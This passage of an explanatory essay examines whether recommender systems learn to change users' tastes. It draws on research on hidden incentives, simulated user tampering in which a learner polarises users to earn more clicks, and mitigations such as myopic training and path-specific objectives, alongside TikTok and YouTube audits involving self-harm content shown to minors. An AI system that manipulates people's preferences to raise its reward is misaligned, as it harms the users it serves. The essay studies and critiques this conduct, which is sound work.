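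The argument also requires that what people see can change what they want, and that the system can detect this effect in noisy data. These requirements are harder to meet than those for introducing someone to a channel she had never heard of, which also leads to more clicks later but may not change her tastes. Russell believed that deployed systems were already changing people's politics. Theory and simulations can show which kinds of system could learn to do this, but only field evidence can settle whether he was right.

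### How selection can favour a change that no model planned

An "auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself caused. The term comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who uses the service, as when inflammatory news drives moderate readers away, or by changing what a given reader clicks on. The shift is not always bad. For example, an effective collision alarm changes its own incoming data because drivers crash less often.

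Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is hidden if the system learns as though the incentive weren't there, and revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. Any incentive to change users is normally hidden for a model that considers only the next click. The paper's main finding is that an engineer can accidentally reveal this incentive by adding an outer loop that selects among models, even without changing the model's goal.

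The outer loop in most of the experiments was population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In one experiment, each model played a simple game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers a model's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A model that counts only the current round should always defect, which scores −0.5 points a round, while steady cooperation would score 0. Without the outer loop, simple models trained only on the current round almost always defected. In large populations with selection, cooperation often took over, although each model still trained only on the current round. Models that happened to keep cooperating scored well because each round included the points from their previous cooperation, so the outer loop copied them even though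 none had planned ahead.

Short-sighted training wasn't a complete safeguard even without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, also counted only the current round, yet it ended up cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so cooperation tended to coincide with high scores.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose readers grow more interested in any topic it shows them, and return more often if they like the top article. Selection among 20 recommenders every ten steps made the predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Recommenders under selection caused more drift than equally accurate ones without it when accuracy was above 60 percent, but less when accuracy was low. Because the simulation assumes that recommendations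 change interests, it can't show how often this happens in practice, but it does show that selection can strengthen the effect.

One remedy, context swapping, moves the models between separate copies of the environment, so that when one model changes its users, the next model gets the benefit. It largely worked in the simple games but failed in the news simulation.

### Is repeated A/B testing such a loop?

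A company that repeatedly A/B tests new versions against old ones, building new candidates on each winner, is running an outer loop much like population-based training. The same people usually stay with a version for the whole test, so if it changes their tastes in a way that brings more clicks, those clicks count in its favour. The company could imitate context swapping by moving users between versions every day, but it could then no longer measure legitimate long-term effects, such as whether better videos bring people back.

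Ordinary testing is a weak version of the loop. A change in users' tastes has to improve results within a launch test of one or two weeks, by enough to detect despite a lot of noise. Companies also test few variants compared with a training run that copies models every ten steps. In the games, selection revealed the hidden incentive more often with larger populations of models and shorter intervals between copying.

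Automation is strengthening the loop. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini language models that redesign YouTube's recommenders. A reinforcement learner ranks the videos, and the agents rewrite its training method, architecture and reward, then choose among the results by live business metrics. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, while human engineers run roughly one to ten. Engineers still supply the initial idea and review the final metrics. In one case, the agents raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 percent by adding to the reward a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. *AgentX* (2026) reports that a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks and raised time spent in the app by 0.561 percent.

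Both systems have guardrails that limit how much a candidate may worsen certain other metrics. These protect users' tastes only if someone measures those tastes. The reported gains are not evidence that the loops select for changed users, because time in the app would rise whether a new version served people's tastes or altered them. But the loops weaken the assumption that a recommender without foresight is safe. Over repeated launches, a company can select for an effect that none of its models was designed to produce and none of its staff noticed. Since people choose the metric and approve the launches, such a case would fit the incentive explanation at least as well as the agency explanation.

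### Hidden preferences and the incentive to change them

A reinforcement learner can find such a strategy without an outer loop. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. It consists of:

- a set of states, which record mainly how the user responded to recent recommendations;
- a set of actions, each of which recommends one or more items;
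- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function, which turns clicks or likes into a number;
- a discount factor for later rewards.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then draw the process as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They show that a diagram with only states, actions and rewards omits differences between users that the system's records don't show. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

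The diagram therefore needs another variable for each user's hidden preferences. These affect whether the user clicks, and recommendations may affect what they become. The two arrows together create a route from the system's choice to its reward that passes through the user's mind:

recommendation → later preferences → later clicks → reward

A system has an instrumental control incentive on any variable that lies on a path from its decision to its reward. It has an instrumental goal if it can also influence that variable in a way that raises its expected reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans use these ideas to define user tampering in two ways. Tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at any step. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations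 had no effect on later preferences.

Few would deny that recommendations can affect tastes or that tastes affect clicks, so the control incentive is almost always present. Whether any influence the system can exert would earn it more clicks remains an open question. The second definition resembles the causal test for agency proposed by Kenton and colleagues, since both depend on what the system would have done if its actions had had different effects. The definition also applies whether the influence is good or bad. A music service that learned to play some jazz to beginners, because they click on more of it after a few weeks, would also be exploiting user tampering.

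Engineers can't directly apply the remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its reward is calculated. A recommender that changes its users doesn't alter the reward function, and the clicks it gets are real. Several of those remedies also require that the system's observations carry no information about the hidden variable, but a recommender has to learn about preferences from clicks. The proposal to reward it for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions has a further drawback, because the system would keep showing her very little politics even if she later took it up of her own accord.

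### A simulation of user tampering

To see whether a standard learner would find the strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Five types of user start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
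| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an item from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on items from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. The rule draws on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, which gives later clicks almost full weight. They then ran 10,000 test episodes with each user.

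The recommender had learned to tamper with every type of user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing items, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing items, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed them left-wing items, which they had become keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same pattern appeared with four types of user not included in its training.

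The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can discover, from clicks alone, a way of changing users that gets more clicks, without any built-in information that users can change. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, with an exception for centrists, and they acknowledge that their users are greatly simplified. The result is therefore no evidence that showing people opposing views polarises them, let alone that a real feed does so on purpose. If opposing views had made the simulated users more moderate, the same learner would have gained no clicks from the detour.

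Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then sticks with the source with the highest click rate so far. It earned similar rewards. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy even though others did about as well. It could equally reassure a regulator, since a company in this position could give up the strategy without losing much. However, ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the crude rule polarises people as well. It doesn't exploit tampering by the second definition, because it would make the same choices if users never changed.

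### A simplified example

Some simplified numbers show why the detour pays. Suppose a user clicks on left-wing items with chance 0.4 and on right-wing items with chance 0.1, and the system already knows this. Each right-wing item multiplies the chance of a left-wing click by 1.1, up to 0.75. (Kasirzadeh and Evans used a random factor that averages more than 1, so the fixed 1.1 is only for illustration.)

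Thirty left-wing items yield 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. Seven right-wing items would raise the chance of a left-wing click to 0.4 × 1.1⁷ = 0.78, which the limit cuts to 0.75. Seven right-wing items followed by 23 left-wing ones therefore yield 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks, almost half as many again. The best plan depends on how many recommendations the system takes into account:

| Recommendations ahead | Clicks from left-wing items only | Right-wing items to show first | Clicks from the best plan |
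|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.20 | 0 | 3.20 |
| 9 | 3.60 | 1 | 3.62 |
| 12 | 4.80 | 3 | 5.09 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 6 | 10.52 |
| 30 | 12.00 | 7 | 17.95 |

With eight steps or fewer, the detour never increases total clicks. The first right-wing item reduces clicks by 0.3 immediately and adds 0.04 to each later left-wing item, so over the seven remaining items it regains only 0.28. Discounting later clicks has a similar effect. Over 30 steps, the detour is still slightly better with a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.8 the system does best by showing only left-wing items.

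A human sets both the horizon and the discount factor, so a human decision determines whether the strategy appears. The engineer who makes that decision needn't be thinking about politics. She may lengthen the horizon because her company wants people to come back next month, and the learner then finds a method she never considered. In this example, business incentives explain the longer horizon, while machine agency explains the method.

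### Short horizons are not always safer

Keeping recommender systems short-sighted isn't enough to prevent harmful influence, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A longer horizon does make more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It also gives the system time to recover any reward it loses while changing the user, as in the example. For a simple case with two possible sets of preferences, they prove that if the changed user brings more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged user could, a sufficiently long horizon always makes the change worthwhile for the system. But a longer horizon can also lead the system to take later losses into account. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but makes people trust later recommendations less, so a system that looks one step ahead shows it, while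 one that looks further may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

Short-sightedness does remove one danger, the incentive to control later states of the world. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove in *MONA* that a system trained only on the reward for its current action lacks this incentive, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to control all later states. Designers can restore some foresight by having an overseer judge whether an action will be useful later, but the overseer must do so before seeing the results, because scores based on actual outcomes bring the incentive back. A company that tunes a short-sighted ranking by how often people later return would break this condition.

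The proof also does not cover harm from a single step, such as one video that hurts the person who sees it. The method removes the incentive to plan strategies for changing users but does not guarantee that the system will never follow one. It may also reduce the system's performance, and its inventors do not recommend it for today's systems.

### Predicting and penalising changes of taste

Another approach is to predict how a recommender would change its users and penalize it for those changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen. They used it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a recommender not yet deployed.

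To decide which changes to penalise, the researchers compared users' resulting preferences with two other sets they considered fairly safe: the preferences users started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender scored well if its users chose items they would also have valued under those two sets of preferences. The table gives the results for simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew.

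| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learner, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learner, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the reinforcement learner got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted system, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The short-sighted system also shifted users' preferences, though less. With the penalty, the reinforcement learner's total across the three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Some improvement was to be expected, because Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised learner to maximise that total.

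The paper describes the 30 percent loss of engagement as slight, but Meta values even tiny gains in sessions, so few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily. If real platforms faced a similar trade-off, engineers could reduce the tampering, but their companies would have a strong reason not to let them.

A company would also have to rely on a learned model of its users, since it can't observe their true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues used such a model for both training and evaluation, it still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it gave the unpenalised system a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An audit of this kind might therefore identify the worse recommender but understate how bad it is.

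These users were simulated too, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation. The method also has to assume how people with given preferences choose between items. Real preferences are probably harder to predict, because they depend on beliefs about the world as well as on what a feed contains.

### Removing one route to the reward

Penalties require somebody to decide which changes of taste are acceptable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid that decision. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and deliberate influence can easily do harm. They give political beliefs as a possible example. They then train a system to maximise only those effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. In the diagram by Kasirzadeh and Evans,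 this means calculating the reward as though no arrow ran from recommendations to preferences.

In a small example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. A path-specific learner calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific learner takes the short path.

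Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating readers' interests as delicate. They scored three versions of the recommender as if interests had, respectively, stayed fixed, developed under random recommendations, or followed a simple rule of natural drift. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15 percent to training time.

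They changed only the score that the outer loop used to pick which recommenders to copy. A company would do the equivalent by changing how it scores A/B tests, so that a new version gets no credit for clicks that came from changed tastes. An ordinary experiment can't count those clicks because, beyond a single step, nobody can measure what people would have clicked on if the feed had changed everything except their tastes. The company would have to estimate this from a simulation or from further assumptions about cause and effect.

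The simulated readers always grew fonder of what they saw, so their interests drifted even under the new method, and somewhat under completely random recommendations. Removing a system's incentive to change people does not stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it, and they know of no general way to prove that it is stable.

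A 13-year-old's view of her own body may be less stable than an adult's political opinions. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a related problem, in which a bandit algorithm assumes that users' preferences are fixed while its recommendations keep changing them. If a feed full of dieting videos makes a girl want more of them, she may be harmed in the same way whether a learner planned the change or a click predictor simply responded to her clicks. This counts against treating user tampering as the main danger for minors.

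### The missing neutral baseline

All of these methods compare a user with the person she would otherwise have become, and nobody can observe that person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for influence that limits how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. The designers still have to choose a reference policy to measure the shifts against.

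The choice of baseline can determine which recommenders are penalised. In the simplified example above, a random feed would include about ten right-wing items in 30, enough to push the user to the 0.75 limit, while a feed of only left-wing items would leave her at 0.4. If the designers treat the random feed as the natural baseline, a recommender that leaves her tastes unchanged departs from it. If they use her initial preferences instead, they penalise any recommender that helps her discover something new. A baseline of "no recommender" is hardly clearer, since it could mean a chronological feed, last year's app or not having a phone.

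Even a perfect forecast would not settle which version of a person the system should serve. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he saw enough. A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment turns him into a conspiracy theorist. One that sticks to his initial preferences protects him, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every possible version of Bob would like it at least as much as having no system, which in his case rules out everything except doing nothing.

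The objection is serious for measuring how much a recommender has distorted a person's preferences, but it matters less for choosing between two recommenders. A company can compare how many teenagers seek out extreme dieting videos after three months with each one, and prefer the one with fewer, without knowing what those teenagers would naturally have wanted. The company still has to judge which result is better, which seems easy for extreme dieting and much harder for politics.

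### Users who resist

Users are passive in most of these models. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead considers people who deliberately ignore some recommendations so that their opinions don't drift too far. It finds conditions under which they are better off adjusting how much they ignore, even though they then see less content.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) compares such people with passive ones in numerical experiments. The passive user's opinions drifted furthest and came to resemble the mix of content the platform recommended. A user who paid less and less attention to recommendations returned to his original opinions but got nothing from the platform in the long run. When the platform occasionally tried other content, it still eventually settled on one recommendation, and both users behaved much as before.

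The platform earned the most from the passive user because he watched the most. In the main experiments its recommendation policy was fixed, so the platform could not have planned to change anyone's opinions. Its earnings rose along with the drift in his opinions because both depended on how much he watched.

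## Whether deployed recommenders steer their users

In simulation, a reinforcement learner with a long enough horizon learned to change its users because doing so brought more clicks. Whether a real service does the same depends first on what kind of recommender it runs. Engineers at the large platforms partly answer this in papers about their systems, which they publish mainly to report gains in engagement.

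### Recommenders in production

In an early case, YouTube's engineers described in 2019 a recommender trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes a choice more likely if high rewards followed it. The system had to learn from records of what an earlier recommender had shown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the earlier system mostly showed the worst ones. Without correction, the new system settles on middling items because the records contain few examples of the best. To correct for this, YouTube's engineers gave extra weight to choices that the earlier system had rarely made, and they tested successive versions on live users. The self-rewriting YouTube system that Google's engineers described in 2026 still uses a reinforcement learner to rank videos.

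*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies a similar correction to maximise the total reward over a session. The tampering strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans found took 30 recommendations, so it could in principle fit within a long session, though real tastes probably shift more slowly than simulated ones.

Kuaishou has published a detailed account of its OneRec system, which works like a language model but, instead of words, generates short codes that stand for videos. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps. Its reinforcement learning uses a random 1 percent of users in the training data. For each user, the system proposes 512 videos, and a separate model scores each one. Engineers train the scoring model on clicks, likes, viewing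 and other behaviour, and choose how much each counts. Because every video gets its own score, this reinforcement learning doesn't plan across videos, so it is closer to a bandit algorithm than to the planner Russell worried about.

Another Kuaishou system, described in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), does look ahead by rewarding recommendations for the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. Kuaishou first used it to raise revenue from live streams, then tested it on 20 percent of its short-video users. A system can also be rewarded for later results without planning a sequence of recommendations. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a bandit that recommends shows and credits each recommendation with up to 60 days of later activity. If a show changed someone's taste and they kept coming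 back for two months, the reward would include that activity too.

Meta and X appear to rely more on prediction. Instagram ranks posts by a formula that adds up separate predictions, although Facebook was experimenting with deep reinforcement learning for notifications by 2018. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the code X published in 2025 also relied on predicted engagement. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X updated the prediction model in January 2026 but still added the predictions together. In the weights X published that August, the value of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that LinkedIn's engineers tried rankers built on language models but chose a smaller model that processes a member's history as a sequence, because it offered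 the best combination of results and efficiency.

The gains companies report don't show that planning is especially profitable. For comparison, *ECHO* (2026) describes a Kuaishou system that simply makes better use of very long viewing histories.

| System | Approach | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec, Kuaishou | Generates videos; reinforcement learning scores them one at a time | App time up 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite |
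| Viewer–creator system, Kuaishou | Reinforcement learning with a long horizon | Watch time up 0.131%; weekly retention up 0.021% |
| ECHO, Kuaishou | Better use of long histories | App time up 0.240% on Kuaishou and 0.373% on Kuaishou Lite |
| Feed SR, LinkedIn | Reads a member's history as a sequence | Time spent up 2.10%; likes, comments and reshares up 3.52% |

These systems replaced different predecessors, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that a company can gain at least as much by learning what people already like as by planning ahead. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that Kuaishou raised daily users by 0.069 percent by recovering interests that earlier training had suppressed, and that its feeds became more diverse. A rise in engagement is therefore poor evidence that a system has changed its users' tastes.

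### Following, amplifying and changing a taste

An observer can't tell how a feed full of dieting videos came about just by looking at it. Suppose a girl choosing freely from an even mix of topics would pick dieting videos 10 percent of the time. A recommender follows her taste if dieting makes up about 10 percent of her feed. It amplifies her taste if dieting makes up 40 percent, perhaps because those videos hold her attention longest, while her free choices stay at 10 percent. It changes her taste if she later picks dieting videos 30 percent of the time from the same even mix. Even that change could be a side effect. Russell claims that the system shows her the videos because the change will bring in more clicks later.

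| | Dieting videos in her feed | Her later choices from an even mix | Would a version that ignored later clicks do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Amplifying | 40% | 10% | Yes |
| Changing as a side effect | 40% | 30% | Yes |
| Changing for later gain | 40% | 30% | No |

Anyone who can record the feed can measure the share of dieting videos in it. To measure a change of taste, researchers have to offer users the same even mix of videos before and after, and compare users randomly assigned to different recommenders, because tastes also change with age and friends. To test whether the system chooses videos for their effect on later clicks, the company has to train another version that counts only immediate clicks. A difference between the two versions would not prove that the system steers users, since a version that counts later clicks may also behave differently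 for harmless reasons, such as avoiding clickbait. But if that version also shifted tastes more, and earned more clicks as a result, that would be strong evidence for Russell's view.

Even the effect on viewing is easy to overstate. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who is looking at winter gloves, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. She might have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates that recommenders generate 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity are probably too high, because they count all such clicks.

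### Test accounts posing as teenagers

Several groups have registered TikTok accounts as teenagers, followed fixed rules about what to watch, and recorded what the feed showed next. Amnesty International published an early investigation of this kind in 2023. Between 3 and 20 minutes into its manual tests, more than half of the videos in the feed were about mental health struggles, according to EDRi's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed risks pushing children and young people*.

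Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports a follow-up in France with three accounts registered as 13-year-olds. A researcher watched each video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. All three accounts received sad videos within five minutes, before the researcher signalled any interest. Within 20 minutes the feeds were almost entirely videos about mental health, up to half of them sad or depressive. Within three hours, all three feeds had included videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

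The first sad videos can't have been a response to the accounts' behaviour. They may not have been personalised at all, since *AutoLike* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that TikTok personalises only 30 to 50 percent of what it recommends.

To measure more precisely how recommendations respond to what a user watches, Amnesty's technical partners copied parts of one account's viewing history onto new accounts and collected 201 recommendations for each. When sad videos that the original account had rewatched made up 4.9 percent of the copied history, almost 13 percent of the new recommendations were sad videos. When they made up 7.6 percent of the history, 16 percent were. Watching self-harm and suicidal content also led to more of it, but the effect was weaker.

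Amnesty International concludes that TikTok multiplies the share of sad content. However, the original account had skipped everything unrelated to mental health, so a system that judged taste by watch time would estimate its interest in sad videos at well above 4.9 percent. TikTok could therefore have been following the account's apparent tastes rather than amplifying them. The test also can't show whether TikTok changes users' tastes, because test accounts have none, and it used only 12 automated accounts.

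The distinction may matter little to a child in distress. Molly Russell, a British girl, killed herself at 14, and a coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. She had viewed 16,000 Instagram posts in her last six months, and roughly 13 percent of them, more than eleven a day, concerned suicide, depression or self-harm.

A larger audit suggests that users also reach harmful videos through search. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, registered as aged 13, 16, 19 or 40, and collected almost 37,000 videos. A language model judged a sample of them. When accounts registered as 13-year-olds only scrolled, it rated 24 to 28 percent of the videos harmful. When accounts of any age searched for terms such as restrictive diets or gambling, it rated 35 to 56 percent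 of the results harmful. After the searches, the share of harmful videos in the feed returned to within a few percentage points of its earlier level.

Saffari and Pierri conclude that search, rather than amplification by the recommender, was the main route to harmful content in their audit. But their accounts scrolled on after a second or less, so they never signalled interest by lingering on videos, as Amnesty's accounts did for hours. The two audits are compatible if a few searches don't affect a feed but lingering affects it strongly. They also measured different things. Saffari and Pierri counted 13 kinds of harm, most commonly sexually suggestive content. The model's agreement with native speakers was only moderate (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

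*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) found minimal differences between what TikTok showed youth and adult accounts. In the larger audit, scrolling accounts in Italy and Sweden did see less adults-only content when registered as 13-year-olds than as 40-year-olds, but material that TikTok bans for everyone was no rarer for minors.

### Real YouTube histories and obedient bots

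An account with invented habits can't show what a real person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, therefore started from 125 real viewing histories, which they chose from a panel of almost 88,000 Americans. Of the histories, 32 were centrist and 93 contained a lot of far-right news.

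For each real person's viewing history, four bots watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed its recommendations. One always chose the top suggestion in the sidebar, one chose a random suggestion from the sidebar, and one chose a random suggestion from the homepage. The videos these three watched were less partisan on average than the ones the real person had chosen. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

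In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched roughly 30 moderate ones, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. The homepage adjusted more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history. A teenager trying to leave a rabbit hole might therefore keep seeing videos from it on her homepage.

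In Kalra's experiment in India, personalised ranking showed the most exposed users far more toxic posts than a random feed did. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because the two studies use different baselines. A recommender could show someone more extreme content than a random feed would, but less than she would have chosen for herself.

The design also cannot show whether recommendations changed a person's tastes. The real person's history already included videos that YouTube had recommended, perhaps for years. If those recommendations had made someone more partisan, Hosseinmardi and colleagues would count the result as the person's own preference. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their data cover only desktop computers and the period after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019.

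Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, used people's own accounts instead of bots. They recruited 1,639 users in late 2020 (*Echochambers and Rabbit Holes*, 2026). Half chose videos freely and half followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second suggestion. Recommendations stayed close to the topic of the current video, creating rabbit holes in the sense that the range of content narrowed. They did not become steadily more extreme, but they drifted towards moderately conservative videos whatever the user's politics.

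These findings are more reassuring about politics than about dieting or self-harm, because forty ordinary dieting videos in a row could hurt a vulnerable girl even if they don't get more extreme.

### Do recommendations change what people think?

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video, while for others the suggestions were evenly split.

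The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Opinions barely changed, and the only clear effects were in one of the three experiments, where some participants became more conservative by 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos, and a series that grew steadily more extreme had little more effect than one that didn't.

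Participants watched for about 23 minutes on average, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short next to a year on TikTok. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups. Feelings may also be easier to change than policy views. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that, in the ten-day experiment on X described earlier, people felt more warmly towards the other party after seeing fewer hostile posts and less warmly after seeing more.

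Of the longer field studies described earlier, Kalra's found no change in users' taste for toxic posts, while the seven-week experiment on X found a slight shift in opinions. So a deployed ranking can change its users, at least a little. At the time, X ranked posts by adding up predicted reactions, and the experiment provides no evidence that the ranking shifted opinions in order to earn more clicks.

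A campaign telling people to go to sleep increased late-night use of a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short clips with this message, and the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users until each had received one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent during the campaign, and use remained higher for weeks after it ended.

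Luo and colleagues argue that some people already liked celebrity content, but the recommender had shown them too little of it to detect this. Their reactions to the clips supplied the missing data, and the system then showed them more celebrity videos. The clips might instead have created the taste, although a single clip of under 30 seconds seems unlikely to do that. The platform could have checked by giving half of these users the old model's feed after the campaign and seeing whether they still watched more celebrity videos.

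In either case, the explanation doesn't require the system to plan. The platform had built it to respond to engagement, so it learned from a campaign to reduce night-time use and kept people up later.

### Supply and demand

In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that critics pay too much attention to the recommender. Video is easier to consume than text, especially for people who drive or work with headphones on, and it is cheap enough to make that there are videos about almost everything. The recommender matches this supply to existing demand. His example is Caleb, a young man in a *New York Times* podcast who got into far-right YouTube and later left it. YouTube had recommended a popular far-right creator to him, but Munger doubts that any realistic recommender would have kept Caleb from ever seeing one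 of that creator's videos. Caleb's views later changed because left-wing creators began making videos in a style he liked.

Munger adds that the story of an all-powerful algorithm flatters the company that owns it. A platform that sells advertising benefits from a reputation for influencing people, so critics have a reason to be careful with the agency explanation.

The YouTube evidence mostly supports Munger. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans and found that viewers often reached extremist channels through existing subscriptions or links from other sites. But Munger warns that the algorithm matters more on TikTok, where people watch whatever comes next in a feed and creators adapt to it very quickly.

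The supply-and-demand account describes most users, but an average can hide a vulnerable minority. Hosseinmardi and colleagues sorted viewing histories by news diet and found that far-right news dominated only 1.12 percent of them, but the same share of YouTube's 250 million American users would be 2.8 million people. That study deliberately included many such viewers and found that the recommender made what they saw more moderate, which answers part of the objection. However, people who already watch a lot of extreme content aren't necessarily the ones a recommender could most easily change.

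Much less is known about vulnerable teenagers. *AutoLike* cites a survey of 78 TikTok users from an Italian eating disorder centre for children and adolescents, in which 43 percent said that TikTok had shown them unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle. The survey relied on patients' recollections and had no comparison group, but it covered people whom the large studies are most likely to miss. The defence that recommenders give users what they want is also weak when a user who wants dieting videos has an eating disorder.

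### How Russell's claim stands

Russell was right that companies would use recommenders that learn from long-run rewards. YouTube had one by 2019, the year his book came out, and Kuaishou has tested one on millions of people. The evidence that deployed systems change what people want is weaker. It comes from audits and experiments that found mainly modest political effects, and none of them showed a system giving up clicks to change a user and get more later.

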